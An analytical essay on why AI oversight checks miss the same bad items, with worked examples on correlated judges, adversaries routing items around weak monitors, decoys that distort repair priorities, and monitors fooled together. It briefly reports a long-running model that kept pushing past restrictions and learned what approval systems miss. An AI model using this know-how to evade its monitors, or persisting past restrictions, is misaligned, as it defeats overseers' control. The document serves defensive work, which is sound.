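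Errors can also overlap because some items are hard for any check. If 100 of the 1,000 items are subtle, each check might miss 60 of those and 40 of the other 900. Even if the checks err independently within each group, they will both miss about 36 subtle items and 2 of the others, or 38 in all. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies Eckhardt and Lee's model of this effect to AI systems that write and test software. In the model, the rate at which two systems both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the same items are hard for both.

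In that case, the checks may have no shared flaw to repair, and the best remedy is a check that catches the hard items easily. A replacement for the second check might pass only 5 of the subtle items but 95 of the others. Its overall pass rate is still 10%, but the pipeline now misses about 7 items, fewer than it would miss if all items were equally hard.

### Programs that fail together

The classic evidence comes from *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the programs vote on each answer. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, and Knight and Leveson ran all of them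 on a million random inputs.

The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. Two or more of the rest failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and shared faults appeared across both universities.

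Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many of the agents made the same geometry mistake, using the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Some programs failed on exactly the same inputs even though different agents wrote them in different programming languages.

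Students working alone are a favourable case. Salako and Strigini (2013) point out that most models of joint failure assume teams work in strict isolation, which is unlikely in practice, and extend the models to teams that influence one another. An oversight pipeline probably needs the extended models, since one team may write the instructions for several checks.

### Panels of model judges

Researchers have recently measured the same effect in language models that judge other models' answers. A common summary is the effective number of judges. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*:

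effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten judges made from five small models, each with two styles of prompt. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On average, strong judges from different companies were about as correlated as strong judges from the same company.

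Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which makes their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, or 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above about 2.6 (1/0.39). All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these questions may be ambiguous, because the correct answer was defined as the majority view of 100 people. But on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models still gave only 2.67 effective votes.

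The effective number measures how much averaging the judges' verdicts reduces random error, so it doesn't directly predict joint misses. Kohli's judges were wrong 32% of the time on average. Raising 0.32 to the power of their effective number, 2.18, gives an estimate that all of them would be wrong on about 8% of questions, but the real figure was 5%. The average correlation can also be low when some checks overlap completely. If two of ten checks always pass the same items and the rest are independent, the average correlation is only 0.02 and the effective number is 8.3, but a route that uses just those two checks gets no benefit from the second.

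These models were judging answers to test questions, not monitoring for rare misbehaviour. A probe and a model reviewer may miss fewer of the same items because they examine different things, but these studies don't measure that.

An experiment by Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, is closer to oversight. AI agents proposed actions such as restarting a job or changing someone's access, and an action went ahead only if two model checks both approved it. This is an any-flag pipeline with two checks. The first check passed 75% of the unsafe actions. The second used either the same model or a different one, and read either the same source of data or a separate one. Multiplying the individual pass rates gives the expected figures:

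| Second check | Passes alone | Both pass, expected | Both pass, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 75% | 57% | 74% |
| Different model, same source | 64% | 48% | 63% |
| Same model, separate source | 37% | 28% | 33% |
| Different model, separate source | 25% | 19% | 23% |

When both checks read the same source, almost as many unsafe actions got past both as would have got past the second alone, so the first check added almost nothing. Using a different model helped on that source mainly because that model was stricter, and it also rejected far more of the safe actions.

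Changing the source helped much more, and brought the observed figures closer to those expected from independent checks. But most of that gain came from the separate source being more accurate, since the same model passed only half as many unsafe actions when reading it. Zheng and colleagues deliberately made the shared source out of date in some cases, so the size of the effect reflects their design. In another test, on financial tables, a check using a corrupted shared table passed 17% of wrong answers, while one using a correct separate table passed 20%. They conclude that a separate source helps only if the check is competent enough to use it.

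### Whether overlapping layers are worth having

Dung and Mai take seven techniques that developers use to make models safe in the first place and compare them against seven conditions that could defeat them. Three of the cheapest techniques share almost all their weaknesses. One trains a model on human ratings, another uses ratings from an AI, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three could fail if a model learns early to fake good behaviour, or if judging its work is as hard as doing it.

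Other techniques, such as AI debate and representation engineering, complement each other. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. This could expose a model that is faking, but it could fail if the debaters collude. Representation engineering, which finds and changes concepts inside a model, could work even if models collude, but it could fail if a model is faking. Both could fail mainly when a model behaves well in training but generalises badly to new situations.

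Dung and Mai reached these judgements by reasoning and describe the analysis as exploratory. A company could make the same kind of table for its checks, with conditions such as "the agent edited its transcript" or "the session is in French". It wouldn't need a record of misses to do this. Any condition that defeats several checks is worth testing with seeded items.

Layers can still be valuable when they overlap. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* argues that making layers less correlated could be very useful even if each has only a small chance of stopping an attack. In the first example above, adding a second check with a correlation of 0.3 still cut the misses from 100 to 37. Ron and colleagues found that a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one very bad program caused more than half of the failures, and the other 47 programs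 averaged about 173, so voting improved on a typical program by less than the first two averages suggest.

These views are compatible, because Dung and Mai's advice is to favour techniques with unusual weaknesses. With a first check that passes 10% of bad items, a second that also passes 10% leaves 37 misses in 1,000 if the correlation is 0.3. A check that passes 30% but errs independently leaves only 30. (In comments on an article about the paper in Foom, an online magazine, a reader objected that an intelligent adversary can make normally uncorrelated failures happen together.)

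### Comparing joint misses with the number expected

The simplest way to detect a shared fault is to count how many items two checks both pass and compare that count with the number expected if the checks were independent. Both checks have to examine the same items, which in an escalation chain means running every check on a set of seeded items.

Take the earlier any-flag pipeline, in which A, B and C pass 40%, 20% and 5% of bad items. Independence predicts 4 misses in 1,000 items. If the pipeline misses 14, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the pairs show where to look:

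| Pair | Both pass, expected | Both pass, observed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80 | 82 |
| A and C | 20 | 21 |
| B and C | 10 | 35 |

Checks B and C miss the same items far too often, though their pass rates haven't changed. The company should look for something B and C share that A lacks. Removing the excess overlap would bring the pipeline back to about 4 misses.

Ghanem proposes dividing the observed figure by the expected one. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and here the ratio for B and C is 3.5. Ratios are hard to compare between strong and weak checks, because the number of items both checks pass can't exceed the number the stricter one passes. When Zheng and colleagues' checks both read the same source, the observed ratio and the highest possible ratio were both about 1.3, so a ratio that looks close to independence meant almost complete overlap.

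One very weak component can also hide a shared fault in a pooled count. If the 48 programs failed independently, they would be expected to have 115 joint failures, and the worst program accounts for about three quarters of these. Without it, the expected number would fall to about 30, but at least 419 of the 429 observed joint failures would remain. The ratio of observed to expected joint failures would rise from under 4 to about 14.

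Checks may still overlap because some items are hard, so it is better to calculate the expected overlap separately for groups of similar items and add the results. Kohli grouped questions by how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy of independent judges with three groups, and 13.5% with ten. If most of a pair's overlap disappears after this adjustment, the company probably needs a different kind of check.

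### Scoring what the checks share

A shared attribute can have its own column in the spectrum, as a check does. It is active on an item when all the checks that examined the item share it.

Suppose a company has three model reviewers, P, Q and R. Each of 180 seeded items goes to two of them, and one flag is enough to stop it. A reviewer reads either the full transcript or a summary that another model wrote. The company varies this at random, giving these numbers of misses:

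| What the two reviewers read | P and Q | P and R | Q and R | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both read the transcript | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 60 |
| One read each | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 6 of 60 |
| Both read the same summary | 9 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 27 of 60 |

Reviewers and pairs of reviewers all look alike, but the shared summary stands out:

| Component | Items | Missed | Miss rate | Ochiai score |
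|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer | 120 | 24 | 20% | 0.37 |
| Each pair of reviewers | 60 | 12 | 20% | 0.26 |
| At least one reads the summary | 120 | 33 | 28% | 0.50 |
| Both read the same summary | 60 | 27 | 45% | 0.58 |

If the summary leaves out the incriminating part of a session, only a reviewer with the full transcript can catch it. Adding a second reviewer who also sees only the summary doesn't help. Retraining P, Q or R would help little. The company should improve the summary or give at least one reviewer the transcript.

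In the table, giving one reviewer the summary doubled the misses, from 3 to 6. If the reviewers erred independently, we would expect giving it to both to double the misses again, to 12. There were actually 27, but 3 and 6 are too small for this comparison to prove that sharing the summary makes the reviewers' errors overlap. The repair is the same whether or not sharing has this effect.

If both reviewers had read the summary on every item, the attribute would have applied to every item and its score would have been uninformative. Zheng and colleagues could measure the effect of a shared source because they deliberately varied it.

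Ghanem suggests six kinds of thing that two AI systems can share:

- training data
- a base model
- a training procedure or vendor
- tools, prompts and sources of information
- the method of checking, such as a learned model or a fixed rule
- the standard they check against, such as a written specification

A shared policy document is an easily overlooked reason that checks miss the same items. Two reviewers with the same document will both pass an action that it wrongly permits, whatever models they use.

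Obvious similarities between checks, such as model family or prompt style, may not predict which ones miss the same items. In Kohli's study, the three most correlated pairs of judges were all from different model families. Hossain and colleagues expected judges with the same style of prompt to make more similar errors, but found no difference on their main dataset. A company that buys its checks from two vendors should still measure how much their misses overlap.

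### Estimating how much a shared cause matters

Reliability engineers use the term *common-cause failure* when a single event disables several components at once, as when a flood reaches both a pump and its backup. Their simplest model, the *beta-factor model*, assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures comes from a cause that affects all the components, and that the rest are independent.

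Applied to the two checks that each pass 100 of 1,000 items, a share of 30% means that a shared cause makes both pass the same 30 items. Each also passes 70 others independently, and these overlap on about 5, for a total of 35 misses. The model then shows what different repairs would achieve:

| Change | Misses (from 35) |
|---|---|
| Add a third check with the same weakness | 30 |
| Halve each check's independent errors | 31 |
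| Remove the shared cause | 5 |

Adding more checks of the same kind cannot bring the total below 30. The model is crude because it assumes the shared cause affects every check, whereas a real cause may affect only two out of five. More detailed versions use separate rates for causes that affect two checks, three checks and so on, but estimating these rates takes more misses than most companies will have.

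Shared causes also affect where people should look for misses. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, modelled nine AI workers that vote, with a verifier that can check some of the results. Each worker was usually wrong 20% of the time, but in one case in ten, bad evidence affected all of them. When that evidence misled each worker 80% of the time, checking the closest votes left 7.9% of results wrong, compared with 9.1% for checking at random. When it misled each worker 90% of the time, checking the closest votes left 10.0% wrong, compared with 9.4% at random, because the workers mostly agreed on the wrong answer and the vote wasn't close. Auditors who read only the items on which checks disagree will likewise miss any failure that every check passed.

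### Choosing which combinations to test

A company that doesn't know which combination of settings causes the failures can choose tests whose results will identify it. A *covering array* is a set of tests in which every pair of settings appears at least once. It can show that some pair causes a failure, but often not which pair.

*Constrained Detecting Arrays* (Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya, 2021) uses the example of a shopping app with three order totals, two delivery areas, three delivery speeds and four ways to pay, which makes 72 possible orders. A set of 13 tests covers all 53 pairs of settings, but "$50 order, Visa" and "same-day delivery, Visa" both appear only in the first test. If that test alone fails, either pair could be responsible.

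In a *locating array*, no two pairs appear in exactly the same set of tests. In the paper's 19-test example, the first of those pairs appears in tests 1 and 5, and the second in tests 1, 10 and 18, so the tester can tell them apart by which tests fail. This works if only one pair is faulty. A *detecting array*, which has 24 tests in this example, is safer when more than one pair may be faulty, because the tester never clears a faulty pair, though some sound pairs may remain under suspicion.

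For a pipeline, the settings could be the reviewer's model, its instructions, what it reads and the version of the probe, and each test would be one configuration. The definition in *Using simulated annealing for locating array construction* (2019) assumes that a test fails whenever it includes a faulty combination, but a weak pipeline still stops many bad items. The company should therefore run each configuration on a batch of seeded items and count the test as failed if the miss rate is unusually high. In the summary example, a batch of 50 would produce about 22 misses with the shared summary and about 4 without it. Requiring every pair to appear in several tests, as *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) does, further protects against unlucky results.

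The number of combinations still grows much faster than the number of misses. Ten checks form only 45 pairs, but the 40 components in the earlier example form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. A year's incidents might include only 20 misses.

With 780 pairs, some will seem responsible for misses by chance. Suppose each pair is active on 10% of items, so that a pair unrelated to the misses should appear in about 2 of the 20. If the company had suspected one pair in advance, 5 appearances would be fairly good evidence against it. The highest-scoring of all 780 pairs would need about 9 appearances to provide similar evidence. The company therefore does better to list a few plausible shared causes before looking at the data, and test only those.

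Comparing verdicts in pairs also gives more evidence of shared weaknesses than looking only at the pipeline's final outcomes. In the earlier example, the pipeline missed 14 items, but B and C both passed the same 35. A flagged the other 21, so they would not appear in a list of misses, even though they are equally good evidence that B and C share a weakness.

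## When an adversary chooses the inputs

Suspiciousness scores and pass rates come from past items. A company that uses them to choose a repair assumes that future items will be similar. This assumption fails when a user trying to misuse a model, or the overseen model itself, picks items with the checks in mind.

Simple spam filters worked well at first, then got worse as spammers adapted. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues observed in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume the data doesn't depend on what the data miner does. Methods that correct for gradual change don't solve this problem, because they don't account for changes made in response to the classifier. Refitting a check to last month's traffic can correct for a new kind of customer, but an adversary will respond to the refitted check.

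The overseen model can have this effect without being hostile. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work for very long periods, which often kept trying when it met a restriction that would have stopped earlier models. OpenAI paused internal access to it and concluded that such a model can learn what an approval system fails to catch.

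### How a repair moves the misses

Suppose a pipeline has three routes, which pass 10%, 5% and 2% of bad items. If natural traffic is spread evenly across them, the pipeline misses an average of 5.7%. An adversary who learns the pass rates sends everything down the first route, and 10% gets through.

The company then repairs route 1 so that it passes only 1%. With the old traffic mix, the miss rate would be 2.7%, but the adversary moves to route 2, and 5% gets through.

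| Pass rates of routes 1, 2 and 3 | Missed, even traffic | Missed, adversary chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 5%, 2% (before repair) | 5.7% | 10% |
| 1%, 5%, 2% (route 1 repaired) | 2.7% | 5% |
| 3%, 3%, 2% (same effort, spread out) | 2.7% | 3% |

The repair halved the adversary's success rate, but all of that benefit came from lowering route 1 from 10% to 5%. The last four percentage points made no difference because route 2 was by then the weaker route. If a percentage point takes the same effort to remove on every route, the company could have taken seven points off route 1 and two off route 2. The pipeline would handle natural traffic equally well under either plan, but the adversary would succeed only 3% of the time under this one.

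*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) describes how payment fraud moved in this way when British banks replaced signatures with PINs. Fraud in shops fell, as the banks expected, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the card present rose sharply. The banks had not foreseen how quickly criminals would switch, and losses from purchases without the card were much higher than forecast.

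Assigning items to routes at random is a partial defence. An adversary then can't choose route 1 and gets 5.7% through on average, the same as everyone else. This works only if every route can handle every kind of item. Even then, the adversary can still choose what kind of item to send.

### Setting priorities by the worst case

Let *pᵢ* be the pass rate of route *i*, and *wᵢ* its share of natural bad items. The two miss rates are:

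natural traffic: w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

adversary: the largest of p₁, p₂ and p₃

For natural traffic, cutting a route's pass rate by one percentage point lowers the overall miss rate by a fraction of a point equal to that route's share of the traffic, which is its Birnbaum importance. Against the adversary, the same cut lowers the miss rate by a full point if that route is the weakest and has no effect otherwise. The company should therefore work on the route with the highest pass rate until it is level with the next, then improve both together, regardless of how many past misses each route accounts for.

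With even traffic, every formula described earlier would also put route 1 first. They can disagree when traffic is uneven. Suppose the company has 3,000 known-bad items from natural traffic:

| Route | Known-bad items | Missed | Pass rate | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 900 | 18 | 2% | 0.05 |

Ochiai, Jaccard, DStar, Kulczynski2 and Op2 all rank route 2 first because most of the misses occur there. Tarantula does not factor in how many of the misses a component accounts for. This is usually a weakness, but here it leads Tarantula to correctly rank route 1 first.

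Most companies face both natural and adversarial traffic. In this example, cutting route 2's miss rate to 1% would lower the natural miss rate by 2.7 points but wouldn't help against an adversary. Cutting route 1's to 1% would lower the natural miss rate by only 0.3 points but the adversarial miss rate by 5 points. If all misses do equal harm, route 1 should be repaired first once adversaries send more than about 32% of the bad items. That threshold is lower if adversaries' items do more harm.

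Pass rate alone is the right measure only if the routes are equally useful to an adversary. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) divide an attacker's gain from an attack by the cost of carrying it out. The best fixed defence, called *minimax*, makes the highest such ratio as low as possible. By this standard, a route that passes 5% of attempts to steal customer data may need work before one that passes 10% of attempts to send spam. Barth and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how the defender has spent the budget, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret gets out.

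An adversary can choose what kind of item to submit to an any-flag pipeline, even though there is no choice of route. Suppose two checks each pass 10% of ordinary bad items and 60% of an unusual kind, and err independently within each kind. The pipeline then misses 1% of the ordinary items and 36% of the unusual ones. If only one in a hundred naturally occurring bad items is unusual, the overall miss rate is 1.35%, which hides the 36% rate for unusual items. The company should compute pass rates separately for each kind of item and look at the highest.

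This takes more data on rare items than natural traffic provides. The 10 misses out of 100 on route 1 are consistent with a true pass rate of about 5% to 18%, so route 1 might be no worse than route 2. Seeded items can narrow that range if the company spreads them evenly across the routes instead of in proportion to traffic.

### Records that someone has polluted

An adversary can also distort the record. Suppose checks G and H are on separate routes, and each has examined 100 known-bad items. G passed 20 and H passed 5, so their Ochiai scores are 0.40 and 0.10. The adversary then sends 60 decoys down H's route. The decoys are harmless and H correctly passes them, but the people or models that label items mistake them for misses. H's apparent pass rate rises from 5% to 41%. Its score rises to 0.56 while G's falls to 0.22, so the company repairs H instead of G.

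Decoys can also make a weak check look good. If 900 easily recognised bad items arrive on G's route and G flags them all, its measured pass rate falls from 20% to 2%.

No published experiment seems to have tried this on an oversight pipeline, but there is evidence from IT operations, where AI agents diagnose faults from *telemetry*, the logs and measurements that systems produce automatically. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues showed that manipulated telemetry can mislead these agents into damaging the systems they manage. Their defence cleans the telemetry before the agent reads it, relying on the fact that most telemetry has a fixed structure and contains little text from users. It reliably blocked the attacks in their tests without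 making the agents worse at their normal work.

A diagnosis can follow correctly from the evidence and still be wrong if an attacker has altered that evidence. *Towards Model-based Run-time Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an example in which an attack has changed the software's records. A diagnostic procedure that uses only those records may attribute the problem to a misconfiguration of low or medium severity. A better scoring formula would not fix this, because the error is in the data.

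*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests three warning signs that also apply to a table of misses:

- The events that one system sent don't match those that another received.
- A single source supplies most of the bad outcomes.
- Someone has changed the rules for what counts as success.

In the example above, the decoys make up 60 of the 85 apparent misses. If they came from one account, that would be a good reason to examine them before ranking anything.

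One source can skew a dataset even when nobody has manipulated it, though. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public disclosures about AI agents. Of the 336 in which a generative system acted, 75 came from a single website, and none of those 75 involved actual harm. Excluding them raises the share with actual harm from 24% to 31%.

Cryptographic signatures protect against forged entries. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents an audit system for teams of AI agents and robots in which each participant signs its messages. When Du and Chen added forged entries to an unsigned copy of the record, the analysis blamed an innocent participant in all 450 trials. The same forgeries had no effect when the record was signed. Signatures can't prevent deletions, but the system detects that entries are missing and reports a range for each participant's responsibility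 instead of a single number.

Signatures wouldn't keep out the decoys, which are real items that arrived on H's route. Du and Chen found a similar limit with insiders who held valid keys. In all 600 simulated incidents, the insiders arranged events so that a participant who had followed every rule became a cause of the harm. The system still never found that participant culpable, because it requires evidence that a participant broke one of its own duties. A company that has written down what each check is for can apply the same test to H, which had no duty to flag harmless items. Du and Chen's results come from simulations and assume that nobody steals a key.

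Seeded items protect best against decoys, because the company chooses them and already knows the right labels. In the example, G would still pass about 20% of them and H about 5%, whatever anyone else sent. The table should therefore keep seeded items separate from items that outsiders can influence.

### When the checks judge one another

The models that label items and review other models' verdicts might themselves be faulty or compromised. Computer engineers faced a version of this problem in the 1960s, when they wanted computers to find their own faulty parts.

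*On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966) models a system as *n* units that test one another. Each test produces a verdict of "sound" or "faulty". A sound unit's verdicts are always correct, while a faulty unit may return either verdict. The task is to identify every faulty unit from the verdicts, given that at most *t* units are faulty.

They proved that this requires at least 2*t* + 1 units. With four units and two faults, each pair could pass its own members and fail the other pair, and the verdicts would not show which pair was faulty. They also proved that at least *t* others must test each unit. If fewer do, all of a unit's testers could be faulty, leaving no reliable verdict on it. Hakimi and Amin (1974) showed in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* that these two conditions are enough if no two units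 test each other.

Suppose five checks are arranged in a ring, so that A tests B, B tests C, and so on until E tests A. If only C is faulty, B reports that C is faulty, while A, D and E each report that the check they test is working. If at most one check is faulty, it must be C, because A would have reported B if B were faulty.

The ring isn't enough to find up to two faults in one round, because each check has only one tester. If C and D are both faulty, C may pass D and D may pass E, which gives the same verdicts as a fault in C alone could. The company can still tell that C is faulty, because otherwise B, A and E would all have to be, which is more than two. It could then repair C and test again.

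Having each check test the next two solves this. Suppose C and D are faulty and the verdicts are:

| Tester | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| A | B sound, C faulty |
| B | C faulty, D faulty |
| C | D sound, E faulty |
| D | E faulty, A faulty |
| E | A sound, B sound |

Counting accusations gives the wrong answer. C and E are each accused twice, though E is sound, and D is accused only once. In every accusation, at least one of the accuser and the accused must be faulty. Each accusation in the table is between one of C and D and one of A, B and E, so either C and D are both faulty or A, B and E all are. Since at most two checks can be faulty, it must be C and D. If three could be faulty, the table would fit both explanations.

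The assumption that sound checks always judge correctly is too strong for AI monitors. Suppose only C is faulty, and it judges D and E sound. The other four checks make eight judgements, all correct except that B calls D faulty. The only explanation with at most two faulty checks is then that C and D are both faulty. This explanation fits every verdict, so a single mistake gets D wrongly diagnosed without any visible inconsistency. If sound checks judge correctly 95% of the time and err independently, the chance that all eight judgements are right is only 66%.

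If each verdict were the majority of five such judgements, the chance that all eight were right would rise to about 99%. But this too assumes independent errors, and a reviewer that misunderstands another check's instructions may make the same mistake all five times. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022) mentions later models that allow correct units to make mistakes, and others that replace fixed verdicts with probabilities. These models suit AI monitors better, but they lack the original model's certainty.

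The limit on the number of faulty checks is also doubtful. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) reports that monitors that read the same evidence tend to be fooled together. If three of the five checks share a weakness, the method may label the two sound ones as faulty with high confidence. A check may also be reliable on one kind of item and useless on another, so it may have no single state to diagnose.

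*POIROT* (2026), in which AI agents audit one another, sets a similar task. Its benchmark plants errors in teams of agents that work on clinical rehabilitation and financial trading. An answer is correct only if it names exactly the right set of faulty agents. For five agents there are 32 possible sets, including the empty one, so this is much harder than naming one faulty agent. The empty set matters too, because when Du and Chen gave model judges accidents in which nobody was at fault, the judges blamed someone every time, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

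A company with a trusted set of seeded items can avoid most of these difficulties by comparing each check's results with the known labels. Mutual testing is more useful when the correct labels aren't known, for example when several model reviewers have labelled real sessions that no person has read.

### Learning from the adversary

There is a good case for paying close attention to the misses that an adversary causes. A determined adversary may search harder than the company's own testers, and a successful attack proves that the pipeline has a weakness that matters in practice. A team working from imagined threats may spend its budget on attacks that nobody would attempt.

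Barth and colleagues express this argument mathematically. In their model, a defender who knows nothing in advance gradually moves budget towards the routes that attackers use. Over many attacks, this does almost as well as the best fixed defence chosen with full knowledge of the system. The defender has to learn from all past attacks, giving less weight to older ones, because moving the whole budget to the most recently attacked route would leave the others open.

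The guarantee is weak when there have been few attacks. With ten routes, it allows the attacker's average profit to exceed its level under the best fixed defence by roughly 40% of the defender's budget after 20 attacks, and by less than 3% after 2,000. The learning defender may do better than that, but a company with 20 known attacks can't rely on it. The result also assumes that the budget is easy to move, which may be true of human reviewers, and that no single attack is catastrophic, which would be false if an agent stole a model's weights.

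In Böhme and Moore's model, a defender can get a better return on security spending by waiting to see which attacks succeed before adding some protections. The defender faces 25 possible threats and is moderately unsure which is easiest for the attacker. If all the spending has to come at the start, the best plan is to defend against 12 threats, and attacks succeed in 2.4% of rounds. If the defender can add protections later, it is better to start with 9. Attacks then succeed in 6.1% of rounds, but the return rises from 31% to 53%. These returns count only the defender's own losses, at $25,000 per attack, so waiting is harder to justify for a company whose misses harm other people.

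OpenAI's experience with its long-running model also supports learning from real failures. OpenAI turned the incidents into new evaluations and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in use. It also replayed a small set of cases with new safeguards, which caught considerably more misbehaviour and missed only actions it judged low-severity. But OpenAI gives no counts, and these replays, like those of the Hugging Face break-in, probably overstate how well the safeguards work, because they were designed with the incidents in mind.

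Known attacks are also a selected sample, like other publicly reported incidents, and Kumar and colleagues warn against using their registry to estimate how well safeguards work. The registry also contains 92 safety failures that involved no adversary. InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests of AI agents, has no such cases because an attacker triggers every one. A company that builds its tests only from attacks could also miss failures that occur without an adversary.

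An adversary's misses are therefore strong evidence that the route they came through is weak, but they are little evidence about the routes the adversary didn't use. If 100 attacks got through on route 1, the company should repair it, but it can't tell from the record whether route 2 or route 3 is the next weakest. To find out, it could send 400 seeded items modelled on those attacks down each of the other two routes. If the pass rates for such items are still 5% on route 2 and 2% on route 3, about 20 would get through on route 2 and 8 on route 3. The company could then start work on route 2 before the adversary used it.

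## Confirming the suspect by changing it

Sending the same kind of item down two routes is a small experiment, because the company decides what each route receives. Scores and pass rates from ordinary traffic depend on which items each check received, so a check can look weak only because its items were hard. Before repairing a check, engineers need to compare it with others on similar items, or change it and measure the effect.

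### When checks get different items

Suppose a company sends some of its hard items to a specialist reviewer and everything else to a generalist:

| Reviewer | Hard items | Passed | Easy items | Passed | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 100 | 30 | 0 | – | 30% |
| Generalist | 100 | 50 | 800 | 16 | 7.3% |

The specialist's overall pass rate is four times the other reviewer's, but the specialist does better on hard items, passing 30% of them while the other reviewer passes 50%. Difficulty is a *confounder* because it affects both which reviewer gets an item and whether the reviewer passes it.

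Confounding also affects published figures. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) examined ActBench, a set of attacks on AI agents. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of the tasks, so the first figure is not evidence that they are especially dangerous. After adjustment, there was no clear difference between services and local files.

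The simplest correction is to compare similar items, here by looking only at hard ones. When there are several confounders, a regression can adjust for them. *Causal inference for statistical fault localization* (Baah, Podgurski and Harrold, 2010) introduced this approach to debugging. For each statement, the method fits a linear model that predicts failure from whether the statement ran and whether the program reached the condition that controls whether the statement runs. The second term corrects for statements that look faulty only because they are in a part of the program that often fails.

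For the two reviewers, the equivalent model is:

chance of a pass = *a* + *b* × (specialist) + *c* × (hard)

Each bracket is 1 if the description fits and 0 if it doesn't. Adding the last term changes the best fit for *b* from +23 percentage points to −20, so the specialist goes from looking worse to looking better. With that term included, *a* is 2% and *c* is 48 points.

Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski (2021), in *Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques*, describe a bug in Google's Closure Compiler, where a programmer had written "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". Ochiai tied the faulty condition with 23 other elements in 17th place. Their method, UniVal, which adjusts for confounding, ranked it 5th. When they left the faulty condition out of the adjustment for a correct condition further down, the correct condition ranked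 above the faulty one. UniVal did worse than a rival method in only 7 of 119 comparisons on real faults.

A pipeline has an advantage over a program here because the company wrote the routing rule and knows what decides where an item goes. If the rule uses only language and a risk score, adjusting for those two is enough. If a person chooses, and tends to give the specialist the most difficult of the hard items, the adjusted gap of 20 points will understate how much better the specialist is.

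Adjustment also can't fill in results that don't exist. The specialist has never received an easy item, so nobody knows how the specialist would do on one. Baah, Podgurski and Harrold (2011), in *Matching Test Cases for Effective Fault Localization*, call this a lack of *overlap* and propose estimating the missing effects. For tests that differ too much, they propose matching each test with a similar one. Here, matching would keep the 200 hard items and discard the 800 easy ones.

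Random assignment solves both problems. If each reviewer got a random half of the 1,000 items, the generalist would pass about 58 of 500, or 11.6%, and the specialist's results would be directly comparable. A company that wants to keep its routing rule can ignore it for a random 5% of items.

### Running every check on every item

The easiest intervention is to run every known-bad item through every check, without letting any check stop an item from reaching the others. All the checks then judge the same items, so routing no longer confounds the comparison, and the log doesn't have the gaps that an escalation chain leaves. The company can use recorded sessions because the test doesn't require doing anything to the agent.

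Engineers can use the full table of verdicts to calculate how many items the pipeline would have missed under any arrangement of the checks, including with any check removed. Filling in the table for three classifiers and 200 items takes 600 verdicts and costs very little. A human reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each item would need about 67 hours, so a company may want to give human reviewers only a random subset.

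The calculation assumes that a check would give the same verdict wherever it sits in the pipeline, which can be false when checks run in a chain. For example, an investigative agent may normally start from the reviewer's reasons for flagging a session. If the reviewer passed the session, the company has to give the agent a general instruction to investigate instead, and the agent may do worse without a specific lead.

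### Replaying misses with one check replaced

The next step is to replace the suspected check with a better version, replay sessions that the pipeline missed, and count how many the pipeline now catches. The replay needs a control, in which the old check examines the same sessions again.

Suppose a new reviewer flags 22 of 40 missed sessions, and the old reviewer flags 12 of the same 40 on a second reading. The improvement from the new version is then about 10 catches, not 22. The old reviewer can catch some sessions on a second reading because the sample contains sessions it passed the first time, sometimes by chance.

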